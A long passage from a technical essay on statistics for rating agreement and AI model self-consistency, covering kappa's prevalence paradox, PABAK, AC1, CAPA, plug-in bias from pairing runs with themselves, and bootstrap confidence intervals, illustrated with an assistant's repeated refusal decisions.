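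The cap also affects how to read the silhouette study by Athreya and Malladi, in which all but four of the models that were more accurate than people scored below the human average of 0.489 for error consistency. The ten people in the study were right 71.9% of the time on average. Against that panel, a model with an accuracy of 90% can't score above 0.44, even if people also find every silhouette it misses hard, and a model with an accuracy above about 89% can't reach 0.489. Accuracy therefore limits error consistency, although Athreya and Malladi describe error consistency as unconstrained by accuracy. The four successful models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.54 and 0.59, so their accuracy must have been below 89%. Some of the others may have fallen short partly because they were too accurate, so it would be fairer to compare each model with the highest score its accuracy allows.

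Randomness within each model also lowers the score. If two models are equally accurate and each has a corrected self-agreement of 0.58, their expected error consistency can't exceed 0.58, because a single answer from either model is an unreliable guide to its response probabilities. A score of 0.5 between them therefore means that their mistakes are almost as similar as this randomness allows.

### CAPA: which wrong answer, and how likely

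Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if one chose B and the other D. It also ignores how close each model was to choosing another option. Goel and colleagues designed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix both problems for multiple-choice questions. For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities the two models give to the same option, then adds up the products across options. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, the share of answers that would match if both models sampled their answers.

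For chance agreement, let r₁ and r₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k the number of options:

E = r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second assumes that each model spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues don't use label rates because an exam could assign the letters A to D to the options in any order. CAPA then has the usual form, (A − E)/(1 − E).

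*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) gives an example in which two models answer six questions with three possible answers each. Both answer the first five correctly and give different wrong answers to the sixth.

| Measure | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Scott's pi | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
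| CAPA | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Error consistency is perfect because the models failed the same question. Kappa and pi treat the correct answers as ordinary labels, so they give credit for matches that two accurate models would produce anyway. CAPA gives much less credit for them. (Mishra and colleagues use a version of CAPA for open-ended answers, which leaves out the second term of E. Including it gives 0.43.)

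Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study models that supervise other models. In one experiment, nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges generally gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the accuracy of the models being marked, the correlation between marks and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In another experiment, a stronger model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two were less similar.

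Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, using one model to check another will catch fewer errors. But these results are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge, and growing confidence may account for part of the trend. CAPA compares sampled answers, so even a model's score with itself depends on how confident it is. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 on every two-option question, its observed agreement with itself and its chance agreement are both 0.58, so its CAPA with itself is 0. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which tend to be overconfident. It also appeared with other similarity measures, though, so confidence probably doesn't explain all of it.

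CAPA can't reach −1 for most pairs of models that always disagree, for the same reason that kappa can't. Goel and colleagues consider this unimportant for exam questions, where models trained to be accurate will always agree to some extent, but they recommend scaling negative values differently for tasks such as preference judgments.

Mishra and colleagues applied CAPA to a single model under different prompts. They gave eight open models the same exam questions in 20 languages, and changing the language can change a model's accuracy a lot. Larger models were more consistent across languages, and each model tended to be more similar to itself in another language than to other models in the same language.

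Part of that self-similarity could come from the model favoring the same letters across languages. CAPA's chance term assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, so it doesn't correct for a preference for a particular letter. A model that answered B to every question in every language would have a CAPA of 1, while its kappa would be undefined. Shuffling the options separately for each language would show how much of the similarity comes from letter preference.

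## Whether a low corrected score at high raw agreement is a fault

Feinstein and Cicchetti's first paradox is that raters who agree on most cases can still have a low kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes two tables in which the raters agree on 85 of 100 cases:

| Both yes | First only | Second only | Both no | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
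| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

When "yes" is as common as in the lower row, unrelated raters would agree on 78 of the 100 cases by chance. The real raters agreed on 85, which is only 7 more out of a possible 22.

Critics consider it a fault that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. They argue that a reliability score should depend only on how carefully the raters work, and that equally careful raters get a lower kappa when one label is rare. If both claims are true, kappa misleads anyone who compares scores from data with different label rates.

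### The same care at two label rates

The two tables don't establish the second premise, because pairs of raters can have the same raw agreement without being equally careful. Gwet filled this gap with a model in which each rater labels any item correctly with the same probability, whichever label is right, and the raters make their errors independently. With two labels, they match when both are right or both are wrong. This is equally likely for every item, so raw agreement doesn't depend on how many items are positive.

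Kraemer's example of a test that is right 95% of the time fits this model, and it works the same way for refusals. Suppose an assistant refuses 95% of the requests it should refuse and, by mistake, 5% of those it should answer. Two runs over 1,000 requests would on average give these counts:

| Requests it should refuse | Both runs refuse | Only one refuses | Neither refuses | Raw agreement | Kappa |
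|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 452.5 | 95 | 452.5 | 0.905 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 95 | 857.5 | 0.905 | 0.45 |

The second premise is therefore true. With only 10 requests to refuse, kappa would be 0.14.

The dispute is about the first premise. The assistant is equally careful in both rows, but its refusals are less informative when fewer requests should be refused. With 500 such requests, 475 of its 500 refusals per run are right. With 50, it refuses 95 requests per run, and half of those are harmless. The mistaken refusals mostly fall on different requests in each run, so a refusal in one run has only an even chance of recurring in the next.

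### Three proposed repairs

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed PABAK in 1993 to remove the effect of the label rates. It is the kappa of an adjusted table, made by replacing each of the two matching cells with their average and doing the same for the two mismatching cells. The assistant from the start had 30 shared refusals, 930 shared answers and 20 mismatches each way. Its adjusted table has 480 of each kind of match, which raises kappa from 0.58 to 0.92. For the 95%-careful assistant, PABAK is 0.81 at any mix of requests, which is what the critics want. Byrt and colleagues also advised researchers to report the prevalence and bias indices alongside kappa.

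Gwet designed AC1 for raters who guess only when they are unsure. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters looked for a trait in 125 people. Both found it in 118, and they disagreed about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet writes that the low value of kappa "would be difficult to justify". But the raters never agreed that anyone lacked the trait. Either they can't recognize someone without it, or everyone in the sample had it and the raters made a few mistakes. The counts fit both explanations, so we can't tell from kappa or AC1 how good the raters are.

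Cicchetti and Feinstein, in a companion paper of 1990, suggested giving up on a single number and reporting *per-label agreement*. For refusals, this is

2 × (requests both refuse) / (2 × requests both refuse + requests only one refuses)

which is the share of all refusals, over both runs, that the other run repeats. The formula for answers has the same form. For the careful assistant with 50 requests to refuse, per-label agreement is 95/190 = 0.50 for refusals and 1,715/1,810 = 0.95 for answers. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* calls this the most informative measure for clinicians, who want to know whether a colleague would give the same diagnosis.

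### Careful runs and random runs with the same raw agreement

The die-rolling assistant, which refuses 5% of requests without reading them, also has a raw agreement of 0.905. It is therefore a good test of the repairs:

| Measure | Careful assistant, 500 to refuse | Careful assistant, 50 to refuse | Die-rolling assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| PABAK | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
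| AC1 | 0.810 | 0.885 | 0.895 |
| Kappa | 0.810 | 0.447 | 0 |
| Agreement on refusals | 0.905 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| Agreement on answers | 0.905 | 0.948 | 0.950 |

PABAK is the same for an assistant that judges 95% of requests correctly and one that ignores them all, and AC1 is slightly higher for the second. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* recommends the B-statistic, which divides the sum of the squared matching cells by the sum of the products of the row and column totals. That doesn't help either, since the die-rolling assistant gets 0.90. These measures satisfy the first premise only by losing the ability to detect unrelated runs.

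Kappa and the agreement on refusals do separate the two assistants. When both runs use the two labels at the same rates, kappa equals the sum of the two per-label agreements minus one. For the careful assistant with 50 requests to refuse, that is 0.50 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.45. A kappa of 0.45 therefore means that agreement on at least one label is at most about 0.72, and the per-label figures show which label it is. They also show differences that kappa doesn't, since two runs with an agreement of 0.72 on each label would have nearly the same kappa as the careful assistant.

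Per-label agreement also needs a baseline, because for unrelated runs it equals the label's own rate. This is why the die-rolling assistant scores 0.95 on answers. Reporting only that figure would overstate the assistant's consistency, just as raw agreement does.

### Why rare labels are harder to repeat

The main reply to the critics is that kappa falls because the task gets harder. F. K. Hoehler argued in 2000 that the supposed paradoxes disappear if one treats each rater as a predictor of the other, and W. Vach titled a 2005 paper "The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter". When few requests should be refused, the careful assistant's answers vary as much from run to run as before, but the requests differ much less in whether they should be refused.

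In *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988), Thompson and Walter related kappa to how much labeling errors weaken an *odds ratio*, a standard measure of how strongly an outcome depends on group membership. Suppose 10% of the requests from one app are dangerous and 2% of those from another. The odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 49, so the true odds ratio is 5.4. Using the careful assistant's refusals as labels, an analyst would find rates of 14% and 6.8%, and an odds ratio of only 2.2. If the true rates were 70% and 30%, the true odds ratio would again be 5.4, but the labels would give 4.5. The assistant is equally careful in both cases, but its labels are much less useful when danger is rare.

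Hospital records provide a real example. Chen, Faris and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*, compared the diagnosis codes for 4,008 hospital stays with what trained reviewers found in the patients' charts. Coding guidelines told staff not to record weight loss, even when the chart mentioned it, so the codes caught only 13% of the cases that the reviewers found. Kappa was 0.19, but PABAK was 0.93. For hypertension, the codes caught 68% of the cases, yet PABAK was lower, at 0.78, because hypertension is much more common and so left more room for mismatches. Kappa was 0.72 for hypertension, so it ranks the two conditions correctly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the charts are an imperfect standard, but that hardly explains a gap this large.

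A rare label doesn't guarantee a low kappa. The reviewers found metastatic cancer in only 4.4% of charts, yet its kappa was 0.83, the highest of the 32 conditions. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who checked dogs' eyes for a defect that should rule out breeding. Both usually approved the dog. On the right eyes, at least one examiner objected in seven cases and both did in six, for a kappa of 0.91. On the left eyes, at least one objected in eight cases and both did in only one, for a kappa of 0.18 despite 88% raw agreement.

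Kowalska and colleagues then rearranged the left-eye results so that the examiners shared 27 approvals and 26 objections, with the same seven mismatches, and kappa rose to 0.77. The rearrangement isolates the arithmetic effect of imbalance, but it doesn't show how the examiners would do on a balanced group of dogs, because it credits them with 25 shared objections that they never made.

An evaluator could collect a balanced sample instead, as Hoehler recommended, but would have to decide whose labels to balance. Chen and colleagues drew equal numbers of patients with and without a code for heart attack, and kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.88. Based on their figures for obesity, the same codes would have very different kappas depending on which labels were balanced. In a sample with equal numbers of coded and uncoded patients, kappa would be about 0.77, because most patients with the code were obese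 and few of those without it were. In a sample with equal numbers of obese and other patients according to the charts, it would be about 0.18, because the codes miss four out of five obese patients.

### What the simulations and the experiment can show

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* plotted the measures against the share of positive items for raters with four combinations of accuracy on positive and negative items. With 95% accuracy on both, all the measures changed with the share of positives, but AC1 and the B-statistic changed less than kappa near the extremes. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plotted similar curves, reported that the paradox becomes evident once one label exceeds 60%, and concluded that it may always be appropriate to use AC1. The 60% threshold is too low for careful raters. With 95% accuracy on both kinds of item, kappa is 0.80 when 60% of items are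 positive, 0.73 at 80% and 0.61 at 90%.

Such curves show how the formulas behave for raters of a known accuracy, but not which formula is right, because that depends on what the score is for. Both papers treat closeness to raw agreement as an advantage, but by that standard no measure could do better than raw agreement itself.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* also has a case study that supports kappa more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by design, and kappa was low although they agreed on most trials. The paper attributes this to the paradox, but it also says that the evaluators "did not have sufficient expertise" to distinguish the less common designs. In that case, the low kappa correctly indicated that their classifications of those designs were unreliable.

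Gwet's simulation compared the measures with a known true value. Two simulated raters classified 20 to 100 people, 95% of whom had a trait. The raters tossed a fair coin for 5% of the people and were right about the rest. Over 500 repetitions for each sample size, kappa averaged 32% to 39% below the true value, and AC1 was within 1% of it. When one rater guessed for 20% of people, kappa was 56% to 60% too low and AC1 was 1% to 2% too low.

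The true value, however, was the quantity Gwet designed AC1 to estimate, and the simulated raters guessed by the same fair coin Gwet assumed in deriving AC1. The simulation shows that AC1 works well when its assumptions hold, but not that a user should care about that quantity. Even when both raters guessed for just 5% of people, they would have repeated each other's "no" labels only about two thirds of the time.

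In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), more than 300 human raters judged the lengths of bars on a screen, where the two longest differed by one to eight pixels. The researchers assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgments. The sessions varied in difficulty, the number of answer categories (two to eight) and how often the most common answer was right (50%, 75% or 99% of the time).

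Because the researchers had set the lengths, they knew every correct answer. They reasoned that two people guessing between two bars will agree on the wrong one as often as on the right one. So they doubled the number of matching wrong answers to get the true chance agreement, and subtracted that from raw agreement to get the true reliability.

Raw agreement predicted this true reliability best, accounting for 84% of its variation across sessions. AC1 accounted for 72% and kappa for 31%. As the share of the most common answer rose from 50% to 99%, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, although the true reliability barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.56.

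The experiment is good evidence about how people guess. Matches due to guessing rose from 2% of pairs on the easiest bars to 38% on the hardest, and hardly depended on how common each answer was. So it is a mistake to read kappa's chance term as an estimate of how often the raters guessed. But the term can be used without that interpretation, because it is also the average agreement after shuffling one rater's labels.

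The ranking of the measures is much weaker evidence, because Zhao and colleagues defined true reliability as raw agreement minus twice the wrong matches, which is the share of items both raters get right minus the share both get wrong. With two categories, this always equals the sum of the two raters' accuracies minus one. Adding the accuracies counts an item twice if both raters are right and once if only one is, and subtracting one removes every item once. The experiment therefore tested how well each measure tracks the raters' average accuracy rather than their agreement. If 5% of requests deserved a refusal, the die-rolling assistant would be right 90.5% of the time and have a "true reliability" of 0.81.

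Kappa's fall to 0.04 also makes sense. In the most lopsided sessions, the raters were right about 78% of the time. If the rare answer was correct for only one item in 100, each rater would have given it to about 23 of the 100, nearly always by mistake. When two such raters both gave the rare answer to the same item, it would usually be by chance.

The raters didn't know which answer was common, so they couldn't score well by favoring it. Zhao and colleagues point out that raters in other settings have expectations about which answers are common, and they suggest studying machine raters. They also list two limitations, the purely visual task and the use of only two raters per session, and call for replications.

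### Words for numbers

Many papers describe kappa in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the bands as slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. It adds that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. Other authors use different cutoffs. According to Kowalska and colleagues, the left-eye kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on the Landis and Koch scale but "poor" on two others.

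The critics' argument is well supported here. The careful assistant's self-agreement is "almost perfect" with 500 requests to refuse, "moderate" with 50 and "slight" with 10. These terms can't describe how careful a model is when a change in label rates alone can move it across three bands.

The Landis and Koch labels, which were made for kappa, are even less suitable for AC1. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events and objects in videos, reports 91% raw agreement between its quality checkers and an AC1 of 0.879. It chose AC1 because most decisions were "acceptable", and called the agreement substantial to near-perfect on the Landis and Koch scale. The die-rolling assistant's AC1 is higher, at 0.895. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 values are not comparable, so the scale is inappropriate for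 AC1.

### Reporting several measures together

The right measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Raw agreement shows how often a label will change if someone runs the model again, and PABAK is the same quantity on another scale. Per-label agreement shows how likely a particular refusal is to recur. Kappa measures how far the runs agree on which items get each label, beyond what their label rates would produce by chance. AC1 estimates the share of items with a settled label, assuming the model labels the rest as if by coin toss. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites a simulation study that recommends AC1 for rare labels and small samples because it varies less from sample to sample. That stability is useful only if the evaluator wants to estimate the share of settled items.

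Some recent papers report several of these figures side by side. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers and had a second model relabel samples of them:

| Question about each paper | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is safety or ethics a main goal? | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Does the abstract mention social harm? | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
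| How does it frame racial harm? | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.95 |

Silva and Oduro explain that 77% of the screened papers passed the "main goal" test, so many of the matches would have occurred by chance. On the framing of racial harm, both models chose "ethics" for 230 of 245 papers. The raw agreement of 0.96 implies that they matched on only about five of the other 15. That score describes the whole set fairly, but it would be a poor guide to how reliably the models identify the exceptions. Silva and Oduro also had a person check the disagreements. On the "main goal" question, the person sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases, which no agreement score could have shown.

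A reader can sometimes work out the per-label agreement when a paper leaves it out. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human annotators judged whether answers were complete and said "yes" only 11.8% of the time. The paper reports a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. The kappa and the "yes" rate together imply a raw agreement of 0.88, with an agreement of 0.93 on "no" but only 0.48 on "yes". So when one annotator calls an answer complete, another disagrees slightly more than half the time.

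Kappa is always zero when one annotator uses the same label throughout and the other doesn't. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of 0.000 in samples like this and describes kappa as "heavily deflated". These zeros don't measure how carefully the annotators worked, but they do mean that the samples contain no evidence that they would flag the same errors. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.00 for one attribute on which two raters agreed about 13 of 14 models and for another on which they agreed about all 14. The second zero can't be right, because with perfect agreement kappa is either 1 or undefined.

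Sometimes none of the agreement scores measures what matters. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pick out studies for a literature review and compared it with a human screener on 8,277 titles and abstracts. The model included about 1,154 studies, among them 31 of the 34 the human had included. Raw agreement was 86.4%, PABAK 0.728, AC1 0.843 and kappa 0.045. Per-label agreement was 93% for exclusions and 5% for inclusions.

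The human rejected 97% of the studies that the model included, so the two aren't interchangeable, although AC1 makes them look almost so. Kappa couldn't have exceeded 0.05 because the two inclusion rates are so far apart, so its low value doesn't show that the model is useless. The useful facts for a reviewer are that the model cut the number of studies to read by 86% and missed three relevant ones.

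Yamoah and colleagues also ran the model three times and got identical labels. They list three temperatures for these runs but also describe *greedy decoding*, which always takes the top-scoring token, so the temperature would have had no effect. They treated the three runs and the human as four raters, which gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.603. Three of the six pairs of raters were therefore the model compared with itself.

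## Estimating the score from a limited number of runs

To measure only a model's agreement with itself, an evaluator should leave out other raters, such as the human in the literature-screening study, and compare every pair of runs on each item.

### The procedure

1. Run the model R times (at least twice) on the same N items under the same settings, and save every answer in full.
2. Map each answer to a label. If the grader can't read an answer, give it a label of its own, such as "unreadable".
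3. For each item, count how many runs gave each label. If xⱼ runs gave label j, the share of pairs of runs that match is Σxⱼ(xⱼ − 1) / (R(R − 1)).
4. Average this share over the items to get the raw agreement A.
5. Pool all N × R labels, work out the rate mⱼ of each label, and add up the squares to get the chance agreement E = Σmⱼ².
6. Compute (A − E)/(1 − E). If E is 1, record the score as undefined.
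7. Resample the items to get a confidence interval, as described below.

Suppose an assistant goes through 1,000 requests five times, with these results:

| Refusals in five runs | Requests | Matching pairs, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 903 | 10 |
| 1 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 31 | 4 |
| 3 | 31 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |

Of the 10,000 pairs, 9,500 match, so A is 0.95. The assistant refused 250 times in 5,000 answers, a rate of 0.05, so E is 0.905 and the score is 0.045/0.095 = 0.47. These are the expected counts for the assistant that refuses 100 requests half the time, whose true score is also 0.47.

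*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the same count of pairs for open-ended answers. A model writes a logical formula for a software requirement five times, and the paper measures the share of the ten pairs of formulas that are equivalent. Answers to different requirements would rarely match, so chance agreement is close to zero and raw agreement needs little correction.

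Step 5 makes the score too low when there are few items. The pool includes pairs of answers to the same item, which match more often than answers to different items, so E is too high. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, simulated numerical ratings and found that alpha was up to about 10% too low with 16 items rated four times each, and up to about 30% too low with four items rated 16 times each. Computing E only from pairs of answers to different items removes this bias, though the correction makes almost no difference with hundreds of items.

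### Why a run must not be paired with itself

Squaring each label's share of the item's runs and adding up the results, Σ(xⱼ/R)², is simpler than step 3 but tends to overestimate agreement. Statisticians call this a *plug-in* estimate because it plugs the observed shares into the formula for the true probabilities. It covers all R² ordered pairs of runs, including R that pair a run with itself, and a run always matches itself, even if the model answers at random.

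Five flips of a fair coin show the effect. Two flips match half the time, so the right answer is 0.5:

| Split of the five flips | How often it happens | Matches between different flips | Matches including each flip with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 62.5% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 4 to 1 | 31.25% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 5 to 0 | 6.25% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.60 |

For five coin flips, the plug-in figure is always above 0.5. After the correction for chance, the average score is 0.2 instead of 0, so the flips look partly consistent.

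For any label rates, the plug-in score is on average 1/R + (1 − 1/R) × the true score. The die-rolling assistant would score 0.2 with five runs and 0.5 with two. An assistant with a true score of 0.58 would get 0.66 with five runs and 0.79 with two, so it would seem to become less consistent as the evaluator added runs. One published metric for agents has this bias. An evaluator who has only the plug-in agreement can calculate the correct agreement as (R × plug-in agreement − 1)/(R − 1).

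The bias can change a study's conclusions. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the verdicts of judge models depend on the wording of the prompt. Counting each call's match with itself makes calls with the same prompt seem to agree more than calls with different prompts, which looks like an effect of the wording. As a check, they gave several "prompts" identical text, so the true effect was zero. With two calls per prompt, the plug-in estimate was 0.041 and the estimate from distinct calls was −0.005.

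With four calls each, the plug-in estimates made Qwen3.6 look more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 (0.025 against 0.019). The corrected estimates reversed the order (0.005 against 0.018). Random variation between calls accounted for 76% of Qwen's disagreement, so pairing calls with themselves inflated its plug-in estimate more. The reversal is fairly secure for the 50 items tested, but an interval that allows for a different choice of items just includes zero.

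*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows that the share of runs giving the most common answer is too high on average in small samples, because the leading answer is often ahead by luck. The paper recommends using the rate of matching pairs, which does not have this bias.

### More runs and majority votes

Extra runs make the average over pairs more precise without changing its expected value. For a request that the assistant refuses half the time, two runs give an agreement of either 0 or 1, while five runs give 0.4, 0.6 or 1, with a tenth of the variance. The gain is smaller when the assistant responds more consistently, because the ten pairs from five runs share runs and partly repeat the same information. If the assistant refuses a request 10% of the time, five runs reduce the variance to about a third.

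With majority voting, the score describes a system that samples several times and returns the most common answer, which may be far more consistent than the model alone. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, twice collected 13 human similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. The reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. They recommend reporting both, because the first describes the labeling process and the second describes the data people use.

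For averages, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of several runs from the reliability of a single run, and in this case a prediction from only two ratings per pair was close to the measured values. Wong and Paritosh know of no such formula for majority votes on labels, so the evaluator has to measure their reliability directly. For a majority of five, the evaluator can collect ten runs, split them into two groups of five, take the majority label of each group, and compute the score on the two sets of majority labels. There are 126 such splits, and averaging over them makes better use of the data. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran judge models 50 times per question, found that the gain from majority voting levels off after about 20 runs.

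### Splitting a fixed budget between items and runs

An evaluator with 10,000 model calls could run 5,000 prompts twice each, 100 prompts 100 times each, or anything in between. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) studies this choice for prompts with two possible answers. If p is the probability of a positive answer to a prompt, Nowak measures inconsistency as min(p, 1 − p), the probability that a new answer differs from the model's more likely one. He estimates this for each prompt as the share of the less common answer in n calls, then averages the estimates over m prompts.

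Nowak proves that the expected squared error is at most

1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

The first term comes from testing only a sample of prompts. The second comes from bias, since the less common answer's share is too low on average in a small sample. The third comes from the random variation of the n answers. For a budget of B = mn calls, the bound is smallest when

m = √(πB/8) and n = √(8B/π)

Both numbers grow with the square root of the budget. For 10,000 calls, that means about 63 prompts with 160 calls each.

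This advice doesn't apply to the procedure above, because the 1/(πn) term applies only to a biased estimate. Averaging over more prompts can't remove a bias that is always in the same direction, so Nowak needs many calls per prompt. Even with 160 calls, a prompt that the model answers by coin flip looks about 0.03 more consistent than it is. Counting matches between different runs gives an unbiased estimate, so errors on different prompts tend to cancel. The bound also covers the worst case, in which every prompt is a coin flip, and most prompts in a typical test are not.

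To see what this does to the best split, take the assistant that always refuses 1% of requests, refuses 8% of them half the time and never refuses the rest. Its true score is 0.58. The standard error in this table, which is the typical size of the error in the estimate, is my approximation for 10,000 calls:

| Runs per request | Requests | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.027 |
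| 3 | 3,333 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.041 |
| 160 | 63 | 0.11 |

Three to five runs per request are best here, and two are nearly as good. More than half of all samples of 63 requests would include none that the assistant always refuses. The best number of runs depends on the mix of requests, but a few runs on many items is a sensible default when the model always gives the same answer to some items and varies on others.

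Research on estimating a model's accuracy supports the same conclusion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a pilot of 30 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU to plan the remaining calls. Differences between questions made up 80% of the variance, so the plan used the other 170 questions before adding new prompt wordings, which roughly halved the error. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for dividing calls between tasks and repeats. For 1,100 outputs on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the method's confidence intervals were typically about 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

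These studies could run most items once, but estimating self-agreement requires at least two runs per item. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs, then using the rest of the budget for new problems. In their data, a pilot of two runs on half the problems estimated the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.10, compared with 0.08 for five runs.

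New items can also be expensive if a person has to write and check each one, so running existing items again may be cheaper. For a pass rate, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives five runs per problem as the best choice when a new problem costs as much as about 88 model calls.

With only 1,000 requests like those above, the score's standard error is 0.060 for two runs and 0.035 for five. Even unlimited runs couldn't reduce it below 0.028, because another 1,000 requests would contain a different mix.

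### Two flags in 200 items

When a label is rare, the score can depend on one or two items. Suppose a model checks 200 documents and flags two of them in each run:

| Flagged documents in common | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| None | 0.98 | −0.01 |

Chance agreement is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802 in every row, which leaves 0.0198 between chance and perfect agreement. If the second run flags a different document in place of a shared one, that creates two mismatches out of 200, which lowers raw agreement by 0.01 and kappa by about 0.5.

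The same model could easily produce any of these rows. If it flags each of two documents 70% of the time and never flags any others, it will flag both in both runs only 24% of the time. An evaluator who concluded from a kappa of 1 that the model was perfectly consistent would be relying on just two documents.

More runs on the same 200 documents would help somewhat. Ten runs give 45 pairs and about 20 flags in total, enough to tell whether the model flags the same documents nearly every time. They wouldn't show how it treats other documents that deserve a flag. At a rate of 1%, it takes about 5,000 documents to find 50 such cases. With a smaller sample, the counts ("both runs flagged one document, and each flagged one more") are more informative than the kappa.

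### Confidence intervals from resampling

The *bootstrap* estimates how much the score would change with a different sample of items. It draws N items at random from the existing ones with replacement, so an item can appear more than once, and keeps the labels from all runs of each item drawn. It then repeats steps 3 to 6 on the new sample, recomputing the label rates and E. After about 2,000 repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores are the ends of a 95% interval. For the original assistant, with 30 shared refusals among 1,000 requests, the interval is roughly 0.46 to 0.70.

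An item's runs have to stay together when resampling because the score measures agreement among them. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) resamples single labels instead. The same label can then appear twice on an item, and if the software counts the copies as separate ratings, the label is again paired with itself and always matches.

The same thing can happen with a method that Zhou and colleagues use for pass rates, which draws problems with replacement and then draws runs with replacement within each problem. For an agreement score, the evaluator should draw only whole items, with their runs unchanged, because the items already include the random variation of their runs.

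E has to be recomputed because the score is a ratio, and both parts vary from sample to sample. Krippendorff's bootstrap for alpha holds the chance term fixed and also ignores which labels belong to the same item. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, found in simulations that this bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Hughes's *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), a paper on a software package, puts the figure at 74%. Holding E fixed can also make the intervals too wide. For the assistant's table, it would raise the standard error from 0.060 to 0.065.

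Resampling whole items and recomputing the score from scratch each time gave nearly correct confidence intervals in the 81 scenarios Zapf and colleagues tested. The scenarios had 50 to 200 items each, and the method worked best with 200. Zapf and colleagues advise against the standard large-sample formula for Fleiss' kappa, which gave intervals that were too narrow even with 1,000 items.

With very few items, the bootstrap also understates the uncertainty, because small samples drawn with replacement contain many duplicates and so vary too little. Hughes recommends a *jackknife*, which recomputes the score leaving out one item at a time. On a well-known example with 12 items, Krippendorff's method gave an interval of 0.46 to 1.00, and the jackknife gave 0.23 to 0.95.

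The bootstrap also fails for very rare labels. If each run flags two documents and they share only one, about 37% of resamples miss the shared document, and the interval runs from −0.01 to 1, which at least shows how uncertain the score is. If they share both, every resample gives either 1 or an undefined score, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 and suggests more certainty than two documents can support.

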